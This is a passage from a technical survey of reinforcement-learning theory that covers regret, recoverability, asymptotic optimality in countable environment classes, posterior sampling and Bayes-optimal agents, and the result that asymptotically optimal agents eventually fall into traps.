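The constant $K(M)$ is the lowest regret at which the agent can gather enough evidence to reject every "confusing" alternative, meaning every MDP that is identical to $M$ in the parts that $M$'s optimal policies keep visiting but has different optimal policies. To reject these alternatives, the agent has to keep taking actions that look inferior, about $\log T$ times in all. This loses little reward in a communicating MDP, but if an inferior-looking action might be a trap, taking it even once may lose too much. Both papers assume a finite diameter, and Boone lists nine earlier works that do the same.

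*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) deals with state spaces that include states the agent can't reach. In the video game Breakout, for example, a player who starts with an intact wall can't produce a wall with a hole in the middle. UCRL2 acts on the most favourable MDP that fits its data, so it assumes that unseen states have high reward and keeps trying to reach them. If they are unreachable, its regret is linear. Fruit and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by ruling out a transition to an unseen state once the agent has tried the relevant action more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times by step $t$. With ten states, two actions and a million steps, that is about 224 tries. Despite its title, the paper assumes that the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach. The agent never enters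 the states outside the communicating part, so none of them can trap it.

Adding explicit safety constraints hasn't removed the assumption either. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) bounds both regret and constraint violation in MDPs that limit the agent's behaviour, but it still requires weak communication. Plaut and colleagues treat communicating MDPs and periodic resets as forms of the same assumption, that all errors are recoverable. They also include a less obvious form, judging the agent only from its present situation. Zamir and colleagues study a measure of this kind, "$\gamma$-regret", alongside ordinary regret, and $\gamma$-regret needs no assumption about communication. Leike and colleagues' guarantee of sublinear regret for posterior sampling also requires a recoverability condition.

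Wang and Si (2026) use the Heaven-or-Hell problem in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* to show that some such assumption is needed. For weakly communicating MDPs, they turn algorithms designed for a known horizon into one fixed policy with sublinear regret. The doubling trick is enough because the best long-run average reward in such an MDP is the same from every state, so it doesn't matter where the previous run left the agent.

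## Countable classes with no optimal policy, 2008 to 2011

In a value-stable environment, the reward an agent loses in recovering from $k$ bad steps becomes negligible relative to $k$. Proposition 11 of Ryabko and Hutter's *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* describes a countable class of deterministic environments where this loss is proportional to $k$. The agent can always get back to the best long-run average reward, but the class has no self-optimizing policy. Three years later, Lattimore and Hutter used a similar construction on the class of all deterministic computable environments, and neither proof uses a trap.

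### A reward that gets harder to reach

The agent has two actions, $a$ and $b$, and the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 2. (Halving them would bring them into the usual range from 0 to 1.) The agent observes nothing except its reward. The class consists of one special environment and an infinite sequence of others:

- In $\nu_0$, action $a$ always pays 1 and action $b$ always pays 0.
- In $\nu_s$, for $s = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, action $a$ also always pays 1. Action $b$ pays 2 if the agent has taken $a$ at least $s$ times and has at some point made an unbroken run of $b$ longer than the total number of times it has taken $a$. Otherwise $b$ pays 0.

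In $\nu_3$, for example, the agent can take $a$ three times and then $b$ four times. The fourth $b$ and every later $b$ give a reward of 2. The best long-run average reward is therefore 2 in every $\nu_s$ with $s \ge 1$, and 1 in $\nu_0$.

No action in these environments is a trap. An agent in $\nu_3$ that has taken $a$ a thousand times can still unlock the higher reward with 1,001 presses of $b$. But it earns about 2,000 units less in doing so than an agent already earning 2 per step, and this shortfall grows in proportion to the delay.

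Testing whether there is anything to unlock loses the agent more and more reward in the same way. If the true environment is $\nu_0$, the 1,001 presses of $b$ earn nothing and the agent's average falls from 1 to about 1/2. A short test early on, after $n$ presses of $a$, can rule out only $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_n$, because it has no effect in $\nu_s$ if $s$ is larger than $n$.

To prove that no policy is self-optimizing for the whole class, suppose a deterministic policy $\pi$ reaches an average of 2 in every $\nu_s$ with $s \ge 1$, and consider how it behaves in $\nu_0$.

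1. Fix some $s$. If $\pi$ never met the unlocking condition of $\nu_s$ while acting in $\nu_0$, it would see the same rewards in both environments and act identically in both. It would then never earn more than 1 per step in $\nu_s$, which contradicts the assumption. So at some step $n$ in $\nu_0$, it does meet the condition.
2. By that step, $\pi$ has taken $a$ some number of times $n_a \ge s$, and has taken $b$ more than $n_a$ times.
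3. In $\nu_0$ only the $a$'s have paid, so the average reward so far is $n_a/n$, which is less than 1/2.
4. This holds for every $s$, and step $n$ comes after at least $2s$ actions, so the average falls below 1/2 at arbitrarily late steps. It cannot converge to 1, the best average in $\nu_0$.

The average may recover between these low points. All the environments are recoverable, so Ryabko and Hutter's theorem for recoverable classes still gives a policy that reaches the best upper average in each of them. In $\nu_0$, such a policy can take $a$ for long enough after each failed test to bring its average back near 1, but the next test halves it again.

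Removing $\nu_0$ makes the problem easy. The agent can then keep making longer tests until $b$ gives reward, since it knows that one of them will succeed after finitely many steps. How little reward it collected before that doesn't matter. Ryabko and Hutter also use the full class, with $\nu_0$ included, to justify another part of their definition of value-stability, which requires the same bound on the probability of a slow recovery after every history. If the bound could depend on how often the agent had taken $a$, the full class would satisfy the definition and their theorem would be false.

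Their Claim 12 is that an uncountable class may have no self-optimizing policy even if recovery is immediate, as already seen in sequence prediction. Randomizing the guesses doesn't change this. For any policy that guesses binary sequences, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol that the policy guesses with probability at most 1/2. The policy's expected average reward on that sequence is at most 1/2, while an agent that knows the sequence earns 1.

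### All deterministic computable environments

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, studied a much larger countable class, which contains every deterministic environment that some computer program can simulate. It is countable because there are only countably many programs. They judged policies from the present situation onwards, using a discounted value. With a weight $\gamma_k$ on the reward at step $k$, and a remaining weight of $\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \dots$ at step $t$, the value is

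$$V^\pi_\mu(h_t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k.$$

A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap $V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ goes to zero in every environment of the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over the first $n$ steps goes to zero as $n$ grows. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps on which it makes them goes to zero.

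Their Theorem 8 has three parts. "Policy" here means a deterministic policy.

1. If the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
2. No computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.
3. For the discount $\gamma_k = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, no policy at all is weakly asymptotically optimal.

The proof of the first part begins with an environment $\mu$ in which the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. Suppose $\pi$ is strongly optimal. Its value in $\mu$ then converges to 1/2. The *window* at step $t$ is the shortest stretch of steps, starting at $t$, that carries more than a quarter of the remaining weight. For geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$, every window is 29 steps long.

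*The policy eventually stops testing.* If $\pi$ plays down throughout the window at $t$, it earns nothing on more than a quarter of the remaining weight and at most 1/2 on the rest, so its value at $t$ is at most $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 = \tfrac38$. Since the value converges to 1/2, there is a step $T$ such that $\pi$ never plays down throughout a window that starts at $T$ or later.

*Another environment rewards the missing test.* Let $\nu$ be identical to $\mu$, except that once the agent has played down throughout a window starting at $T$ or later, down gives reward 1 from the last step of that window onward. A program for $\nu$ needs only $T$ and the discount function, so $\nu$ is computable and belongs to the class. $T$ need not be computable from $\pi$, so the argument also covers policies that no program can compute.

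The policy $\pi$ receives the same inputs in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, so it acts the same way. It never completes the required window and never earns more than 1/2 on any step.

*The gap does not shrink to zero.* From any step $t \ge T$, the agent could play down forever. It would earn 0 until the end of the window and 1 on every later step. The steps before the end of the window carry at most a quarter of the weight, so the best value is at least 3/4, and the gap is at least 1/4 at every step from $T$ onwards. So $\pi$ is not strongly optimal in $\nu$.

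The strong criterion rules out even tests that hardly affect total reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent could play down for 29 steps starting at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In $\mu$, these tests take up at most 580 of the first million steps. In $\nu$, whatever $T$ is, the agent unlocks the reward soon after step $2T$ at the latest. This policy is self-optimizing for the class of $\mu$ and all such $\nu$, but it isn't strongly optimal, because its value in $\mu$ drops at the start of every test.

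A deterministic policy has to decide in advance when it will test. A randomized policy that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores infinitely often, but its expected loss from exploring at step $t$ goes to zero as $t$ grows. Leike and colleagues had left open whether randomization could make strong optimality possible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that it can by constructing a randomized policy that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as the agent does not become ever more farsighted.

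The second part of Theorem 8 has a much shorter proof. Given a computable policy $\pi$, consider the environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the one $\pi$ would choose, and 0 otherwise. This environment is computable because $\pi$ is. In it, $\pi$ always gets 0, while the best policy always gets 1. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out that such an environment is about as complex as $\pi$, so the result matters most when the environment is adversarial or is itself a learning agent. The proof doesn't cover programs with access to random numbers. They thought it unlikely that such a program could be weakly optimal, but left the question open.

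The third part again uses tests that grow with the agent's age. With the discount $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, the remaining weight at step $t$ is $1/t$, and half of it lies within the next $t$ steps. As with Hutter's flattening discount, the agent therefore gives weight to rewards that take as long to unlock as it has already been running.

In the starting environment, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives $1/2 - \varepsilon$. If the agent plays down from step $t$ to step $2t$, its value is at least $\varepsilon/4$ below 1/2 for the first half of that run, which is a quarter of all steps up to $2t$. The average gap at step $2t$ is therefore at least about $\varepsilon/16$, so a weakly optimal policy can make only finitely many such runs. After the last one, an alternative environment can offer a reward of 1 for a run of down from some step $t$ to step $2t$, and the agent will never discover it.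 With $\varepsilon = 1/4$, always playing down has a value of at least 5/8, while the policy's value is at most 1/2, so the gap remains at least 1/8 forever.

This is the same difficulty as in Proposition 11. If each test takes as long as everything before it, the agent can neither keep testing nor safely stop.

### Bursts of exploration

When the horizon does not grow, tests of a fixed length become negligible if the agent makes them rarely enough. In Theorem 11, Lattimore and Hutter use this to define a policy for geometric discounting that, with probability one, is weakly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment.

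The policy lists all the environments in the class and, most of the time, follows the optimal policy for the first one consistent with the history. At each step $n$, it starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/n$. For about $\log n$ steps, the agent then chooses its actions by coin flips. In its first million steps, the agent starts about 14 bursts and spends roughly a hundred steps on them, so exploration takes up a vanishing share of its time.

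The bursts have to become longer because the agent doesn't know how long it needs to test. With any fixed limit, it would miss some rewards that come only after a slightly longer run of apparently bad actions. But with geometric discounting, for any chosen tolerance there is a distance $h$ beyond which rewards change the value by less than that tolerance, and $h$ does not depend on the current step. Eventually, every burst is longer than $h$.

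The proof first shows that the agent eventually stops changing its model of the world. Once the history contradicts an environment, that environment stays ruled out, and the history never contradicts the true environment $\mu$. The agent therefore moves down its list only finitely many times and ends with some environment $\nu$, which may not be $\mu$.

Suppose that the optimal policy for $\nu$ were not weakly optimal in $\mu$. Then at a non-negligible share of steps, the optimal policy for $\mu$ would do noticeably better, and following it for $h$ steps would produce observations that contradict $\nu$. With probability one, infinitely many bursts begin at such steps. In each of them, the coin flips have the same positive probability of matching the optimal actions for $\mu$ for $h$ steps. So one burst eventually eliminates $\nu$, contradicting the assumption that the agent keeps $\nu$ forever.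 The optimal policy for $\nu$ is therefore weakly optimal in $\mu$, and the bursts are rare enough that the agent is weakly optimal too.

This guarantee is purely asymptotic. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.1, $h$ is 22, and the proof needs 23 coin flips in a row to come out right. The probability is about one in eight million per burst, and the agent makes only 14 bursts in a million steps. The policy is also incomputable, as the second part of Theorem 8 requires, because no program can always find the first consistent environment. For smaller classes whose members a program can list, such as finite deterministic MDPs with rational rewards, a computer with a source of random numbers can run the policy.

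Weakly optimal policies also exist under some non-geometric discounts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents Lattimore's later theorem that any countable class of environments, including random ones, has a weakly optimal policy if the effective horizon grows more slowly than $t$. The effective horizon is the number of steps that carry nearly all the remaining weight. For the discount $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, the effective horizon grows in proportion to $t$, and the third part of Theorem 8 applies.

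### Bayesian agents that stop exploring

Hutter had conjectured that his agent AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent for a prior over all computable environments, would be weakly asymptotically optimal without added exploration. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI can be suboptimal and extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to every fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key to the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

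In a small constructed example, the action up always gives a reward of 1/2. Down normally gives 0, but the agent assigns probability $w$ to the hypothesis that 29 consecutive downs will unlock a reward of 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, testing this hypothesis lowers the agent's value from 0.5 to about 0.37 if it is false and raises it to about 0.75 if it is true, so testing is worthwhile only if $w$ is greater than about 1/3. An agent with $w = 0.01$ therefore plays up. Up gives 1/2 whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the agent learns nothing from it, $w$ stays at 0.01, and the agent makes the same choice at every later step, never testing the hypothesis even if it is true.

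The Bayes-optimal agent is right by its own standards to skip the test, because given its beliefs, it expects to lose more from the test than it would gain. The agent in Theorem 11 explores in bursts even when the expected benefit doesn't justify it.

This is consistent with Hutter's theorem that the Bayes-optimal policies succeed whenever any policies do, although the two results seem to conflict. The discounted version of that theorem assumes policies that do well after every history, including histories produced by another agent. The policy in Theorem 11 does well only after histories it produced itself, because it relies on its own exploration, and Lattimore and Hutter note that no modification can remove this limitation. The version with a horizon does not conflict either, because it lets the agent become more patient while the environments stay the same. In the example, an agent with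 $w = 0.01$ still does not test at $\gamma = 0.999$, but at $\gamma = 0.9999$ the loss from the 29 steps is small enough that it does.

### Hidden rewards are not traps

Traps play no part in Theorem 8, although the class of all deterministic computable environments contains them, including both environments of the Heaven-or-Hell problem. This is because asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with the best it can still do. In the environments used to prove the first and third parts, the higher reward remains available forever. The agent fails to get it because it must first go through a run of poor rewards, and nothing it observes before reaching the higher reward shows whether that reward exists.

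Whether this is an obstacle depends on the definition of success. In an environment with a trap, the first wrong action loses a lot of reward at every horizon. Searching for a hidden reward can also lose a lot if the agent begins late in a long life, but it loses little if the agent plans the search from the start. A policy that may depend on the horizon can plan this way.

### Policies chosen for the horizon

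If policies may depend on the horizon, a countable class is learnable exactly when every finite subset of it is learnable. If a class is learnable, so are its subsets, because the same policies learn them. The converse follows from the diagonal argument in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which the agent uses policies built for the first $n$ environments on a list and $n$ increases with the horizon.

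The class has to be countable, because otherwise some environments would never appear on the list and the result can fail. It fails for the class of all binary sequences. Any finite set of $N$ sequences is learnable, since an agent that always predicts with the first sequence consistent with the history makes at most $N-1$ mistakes. But the whole class is not learnable. For any policies $\pi_T$, we can build a sequence by choosing at each step a symbol that the policy guesses with probability at most 1/2, using $\pi_{10}$ for steps 1 to 10, $\pi_{100}$ for steps 11 to 100, and so on. The average regret of $\pi_T$ on this sequence is then at least 0.45 at every horizon $T = 10, 100, \dots$

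The diagonal argument also gives no bound on how fast the agent learns. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy uses it to extend a theorem about agents with a mentor from finite to countable classes. The theorem bounds discounted regret by a constant times $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ for a finite class, but Kosoy concludes only that a countable class is learnable. The proof for $N$ hypotheses gives them equal probabilities at the start and has the agent discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold smaller than $1/N$. This is impossible with infinitely many hypotheses, so the agent has to consider a finite number of them and increase that number as it becomes more patient. How patient it must be before it considers a particular environment depends on that environment's place in the list and on how hard the earlier ones are to learn.

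Proposition 11 illustrates this. For a horizon of $T$ steps, let the agent take $a$ for $m = \lceil \sqrt{T} \rceil$ steps and then $b$ for $m+1$ steps. If the last $b$ gives a reward of 2, the agent continues with $b$. Otherwise it takes $a$ for the remaining steps.

In $\nu_0$, the agent loses $m+1$ units by testing. In $\nu_s$ with $s \le m$, the best policy unlocks the reward after $s$ presses of $a$ and earns $2T - 3s$, while the agent earns $2T - 3m$. The agent's regret is therefore $3(m-s)$, less than $3m$. Both losses grow like $\sqrt{T}$, so average regret goes to zero in every environment of the class.

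| Horizon | Average regret in $\nu_0$ | Average regret in $\nu_1$ | Average regret in $\nu_{2000}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.410 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.995 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

The definition permits the slow learning in the last column. Until the horizon reaches about four million, the agent's test comes too early to unlock the reward in $\nu_{2000}$. At a horizon of one million, the agent misses about half of what it could earn. At every horizon, it does this badly in some environments further down the list. No other choice of test would remove the problem completely. A deterministic policy that can unlock the reward in $\nu_{T/4}$ within $T$ steps must waste more than $T/4$ steps on $b$ in $\nu_0$, and one that can't unlock it loses at least $T/4$ in $\nu_{T/4}$. So the class is learnable, but no rate of learning holds for all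 its members.

The reduction to finite subsets fails for a single fixed policy, as this class shows. The whole class has no self-optimizing policy, although the finite class $\{\nu_0, \dots, \nu_n\}$ has one, which takes $a$ for $n$ steps and $b$ for $n+1$ steps and then continues with whichever action pays more. The agent also can't run this policy for a million steps and then restart it with a longer horizon. By the end of the first run in $\nu_0$, it has taken $a$ 998,999 times, so for its next useful test it must take $b$ almost a million times. An agent that had planned for a hundred million steps from the beginning would have needed to take $b$ only 10,001 times.

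## Policies that count as optimal after falling into a trap, 2011 to 2020

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent only with the best it can still do. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out in 2011 that an agent that walks into a "hell" state it can't leave therefore counts as optimal from then on. They thought this was unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments that don't allow recovery. They added that algorithms for finite MDPs that are guaranteed to be nearly optimal on all but a limited number of steps have the same defect.

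Because the standard does not penalize past mistakes, an agent can meet it even in classes of environments that are not learnable. Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that posterior sampling meets one version of the standard in every countable class, with or without traps.

### Posterior sampling in any countable class

At time step $t$, their algorithm draws an environment $\rho$ from the agent's current beliefs and follows the optimal policy for $\rho$ for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps before drawing again. The effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ is the number of steps after which less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight is left, and the $\varepsilon_t$ are positive numbers that decrease to zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent follows the same policy for 459 steps when $\varepsilon_t = 0.01$ and for 688 steps when $\varepsilon_t = 0.001$. This gives it time to complete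 a plan whose reward comes only at the end.

Theorem 4 of the paper says that if the true environment $\mu$ belongs to the class and has positive prior probability, then

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\big] \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The theorem allows environments that are random and only partly observable, and it puts no further condition on the discount function. The property, called *asymptotic optimality in mean*, allows the agent to make serious mistakes forever, as long as the probability of making one at step $t$ goes to zero. Weak asymptotic optimality instead limits the share of time spent on mistakes. Neither property implies the other, and Leike and colleagues left open whether posterior sampling is also weakly asymptotically optimal.

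They did show that it isn't strongly optimal. In their counterexample, the agent keeps testing the hypothesis that a two-step detour has become worthwhile. After the first step of each test, turning back would be better, but the agent has committed to the plan, so it loses $(\gamma - \gamma^2)/2$ in value, about 0.005 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The loss does not shrink, however late the test comes.

### Why the sampled policies become good

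*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's thesis, gives an intuition for the theorem. If the agent draws an environment that predicts more reward than the true one can give, it acts on that prediction and gets less reward than predicted. If it draws an environment that predicts too little reward, acting on it may not rule it out. But the agent sometimes draws a better environment, and then it gets more reward than the pessimistic one predicts.

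This argument is hard to make exact when rewards are random, so the formal proof takes another route.

With probability one, the agent's belief in each environment converges, and its belief in the true one does not go to zero. Eventually the agent assigns nearly all the probability to a finite set of environments, and at least some fixed probability $w_{\min} > 0$ to each of them.

A Bayesian agent's predictions about the results of its own behaviour converge to the truth. If an environment's predictions about those results kept differing from the truth, the evidence would drive its probability towards zero. The environments that remain plausible therefore give the same predictions about what the agent will see.

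*The surviving environments' predictions for each sampled policy also converge.* The agent draws policies at random, and may draw twice within one effective horizon. Both draws select any given surviving environment $\nu$ with probability at least $w_{\min}^2$, in which case the agent follows the optimal policy for $\nu$ for the whole horizon. So if two environments' predictions for that policy differ by $D$, their predictions for the agent's actual future differ by at least $w_{\min}^2 D$. This second difference goes to zero while $w_{\min}$ stays fixed, so $D$ goes to zero too.

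*The sampled policy is therefore nearly optimal.* Write $\pi^*_\mu$ and $\pi^*_\rho$ for the optimal policies of the true and the sampled environment, and suppose that the two environments disagree by at most $\eta$ about the value of either policy. Then

$$V_\mu^{\pi^*_\mu} \;\le\; V_\rho^{\pi^*_\mu} + \eta \;\le\; V_\rho^{\pi^*_\rho} + \eta \;\le\; V_\mu^{\pi^*_\rho} + 2\eta.$$

The middle inequality holds because $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy in $\rho$. So the policy the agent follows loses at most $2\eta$ in the true environment. The probability of an unlucky draw or history goes to zero, and values never exceed 1, so the expected gap goes to zero.

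The proof does not require the agent to still have good options. The agent's beliefs settle just as well inside a trap, where its actions may no longer matter in any environment consistent with its observations.

In the Heaven-or-Hell problem they settle after one step. Suppose the agent gives $\mu_1$ prior probability $w$ and $\mu_2$ probability $1-w$. It draws $\mu_2$ with probability $1-w$ and then presses $\alpha$, which is the wrong button in $\mu_1$. Hence

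$$R_T(\pi,\mu_1) = (1-w)\,T, \qquad R_T(\pi,\mu_2) = w\,T.$$

With equal priors, both regrets are $T/2$, which is the same as for an agent that flips a coin and is the lowest possible worst-case regret. In $\mu_1$, the gap between the best available value and the agent's own is $1-w$ before the first press and 0 afterwards, so the agent satisfies Theorem 4 from the second step onwards, whichever state it is in.

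### When asymptotic optimality does limit regret

Leike and colleagues also asked when the guarantee carries over to regret. Their answer requires every earlier mistake to lose its importance. In their definition, an environment is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big]\Big| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

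The first term describes an agent that has acted optimally for $t-1$ steps, and the second describes an agent that has followed some other policy $\pi$, however harmful. Both agents act optimally from step $t$ onwards, and the difference in their expected future reward must approach zero as $t$ grows. In either Heaven-or-Hell environment, the difference is 1 at every step after the first.

Ryabko and Hutter's notion of recoverability concerns long-run averages, but this one depends on the discount function, and geometric discounting makes it very hard to satisfy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, if the operator forces the machine that then jams for ten steps, the best value just afterward is $\gamma^{10} \approx 0.904$ instead of 1. The loss is the same at step one million as at step ten, so the machine fails the condition even though the jam is temporary. The discount $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$,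 which Leike and colleagues suggest, makes the agent more farsighted over time. Its effective horizon for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and 9,200 at step one million. The jam then lowers the best value by 5% at step 10,000 and by 0.5% at step one million, and the loss tends to zero, so the machine meets the condition. More generally, every finite weakly communicating MDP meets the condition if the horizon grows without limit, even if the agent can't see the state.

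The discount function's weights must also be positive and never increase, or the agent might neglect steps that count fully towards regret. The effective horizon must grow more slowly than $t$, or the agent might keep exploring for a fixed share of its life.

Under these assumptions, any policy $\pi$ that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret. Let $\pi_m$ be the best policy for the first $m$ steps. For large $t$,

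$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_m}_\mu\big[V^{\pi_m}_\mu(h_t)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi_m}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\big[V^{\pi}_\mu(h_t)\big].$$

Recoverability gives the first approximation: the informed policy has not brought itself into a much better position than the agent. Asymptotic optimality gives the second: the agent makes nearly full use of the position it is in. So from some step $t_0$ onwards, the informed policy's discounted future reward exceeds the agent's by less than $\varepsilon$. A technical lemma turns this statement about discounted values into one about plain sums. For $\varepsilon \le 1/3$, it implies that average regret over $m$ steps satisfies

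$$\frac{R_m(\pi,\mu)}{m} \;\le\; \varepsilon + \frac{t_0 + 2H_m(\varepsilon)}{m}.$$

Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $t_0 = 10{,}000$, with the discount just described. The bound on average regret is then 0.038 over a million steps and 0.012 over a hundred million. As the number of steps grows, the bound tends to $\varepsilon$, which can be arbitrarily small, though the theorem doesn't give the required size of $t_0$. In the Heaven-or-Hell problem the first approximation fails, because the informed policy always reaches a value of 1 and the agent often reaches a value of 0.

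The converse of the theorem is false. An agent that pulls the worse arm of a two-armed bandit at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 mistakes in a million steps. Yet with geometric discounting, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is at least $1-\gamma$ at each mistake, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

Where recovery is impossible, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret if it maximizes discounted reward. In a constructed example, the owner of a forest makes one choice at the start. Felling everything brings reward 1 for a hundred steps and 0 afterwards, and careful management brings 1/2 forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, felling is optimal because its discounted value is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.634$, compared with 0.5 for management. Over 10,000 steps, however, felling earns 100 where management would have earned 5,000, because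 the owner discounts too steeply for the horizon on which we measure regret. At $\gamma = 0.999$, felling is worth only 0.095 and the owner chooses management. The definition of learnability avoids the problem by letting the policy give more weight to later rewards as the horizon grows.

Later work uses the same measure under another name. Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, define "residual regret" as the reward an agent loses from the current period onwards. For environments that differ in an unknown parameter with finitely many possible values, they prove that posterior sampling drives expected residual regret to zero exponentially fast and that its belief in the true parameter converges to certainty. Theorem 4 establishes neither a rate nor convergence to certainty. But Adelman and colleagues assume that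 the agent can move from any state to every region of the state space. This rules out traps, so low residual regret can't conceal one in their setting.

### An asymptotically optimal agent presses the button

In some classes of environments, asymptotic optimality forces the agent into traps, beyond merely failing to penalize them. A constructed class of two environments shows this. In both, the agent can wait, with reward 1/2 per step, or press a button whose effect is permanent. The button brings reward 0 forever in $\nu_0$ and reward 1 forever in $\nu_1$.

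Suppose a policy acting in $\nu_1$ has probability $q$ of never pressing the button. On histories where it never presses, its value approaches 1/2 while a value of 1 remains available, so the expected gap stays at about $q/2$ or more. An asymptotically optimal policy must therefore have $q = 0$. But $\nu_0$ looks exactly like $\nu_1$ until the agent presses, so the policy also presses the button in $\nu_0$ with probability one.

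The prior makes no difference to this conclusion. If a posterior-sampling agent gives $\nu_1$ a probability of 1%, it learns nothing by waiting, so it presses with probability 1% at every new draw. It has an even chance of having pressed after 69 draws, and a 99.9% chance after 688. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs never presses, since it expects 0.01 from the button and 0.5 from waiting. Its average regret is 0 in $\nu_0$ and 1/2 in $\nu_1$, while that of posterior sampling approaches 1/2 in $\nu_0$ and 0 in $\nu_1$. The class isn't learnable, so every policy does badly in at least one environment, and an asymptotically optimal policy must do badly in the one with the trap. Leike's thesis credits Toby Ord with the general formulation that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

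In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a theorem of this kind for the class of all computable environments. They call an event *accessible infinitely often* if some recognizable type of situation keeps recurring and, from every such situation, a fixed computable plan of $k$ steps would cause the event with probability at least some $\varepsilon > 0$. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible. The theorem also needs a "No Heaven" assumption, that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1. This assumption allows occasional perfect rewards but rules out near-perfect rewards forever.

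Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability one every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The paper's title refers to one such event, the agent's own destruction. The agent either is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated.

The proof first shows that such an agent tries every computable plan in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose that the agent carries out some computable plan in one of these situations only $n-1$ times.

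1. Consider another environment that behaves exactly like the true one until someone carries out the plan for the $n$th time, and gives maximal reward forever afterwards. A program can simulate the situation, the plan and the counting, so this environment can stand in for the true one in the class of computable environments.
2. The agent never makes the $n$th attempt, so it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way.
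3. For a plan of one step, the agent keeps returning to a point where one more action would bring a value of 1. By the No Heaven assumption, its own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap in the other environment doesn't go to zero, which contradicts strong optimality.
4. For longer plans, the same argument applies to the last step. If the agent completes the first $m-1$ steps infinitely often, it must also take the $m$th step infinitely often.

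If destruction remains accessible, the agent carries out the dangerous plan infinitely often and survives each attempt with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

The No Heaven assumption matters in the third step because no alternative can offer much more reward to an agent that already receives almost the maximum. One could in principle stop an agent from exploring by giving it maximal reward forever, but Cohen and colleagues remark that this basically amounts to freezing its policy. A second theorem covers weakly optimal agents in situations that take up a positive share of their time.

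Calling the agent "incapacitated" is an interpretation that the theorem itself does not imply. A danger can become inaccessible because the agent is paralysed or because someone has fenced off the cliff. Cohen and colleagues concede that a chess program is not handicapped by being unable to destroy itself. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself, since a person can do so with even a pen.

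According to the 2020 paper, all the asymptotically optimal agents it reviews try everything, even without the No Heaven assumption. One is posterior sampling, which the paper lists as weakly optimal, although Leike and colleagues had proved only optimality in mean. Another is the randomized policy that Cohen and colleagues built in 2019, which explores more often when it expects to learn more. Its prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, so its probability of exploring goes to zero, but it can still learn something from an untested trap. In the 2020 paper's simulations, each cell of a ten-by-ten grid held a trap with probability 0.2, a trap gave a reward of −30 forever, and these agents explored until they fell into one.

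The obvious alternative is to stop exploring. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would lead to flight, and being bothered that the only way to find out was to risk the jump. A Bayes-optimal agent may decide that such experiments aren't worth the risk and never try them. Orseau had presented this as a failure of optimality, but Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable in light of their theorem.

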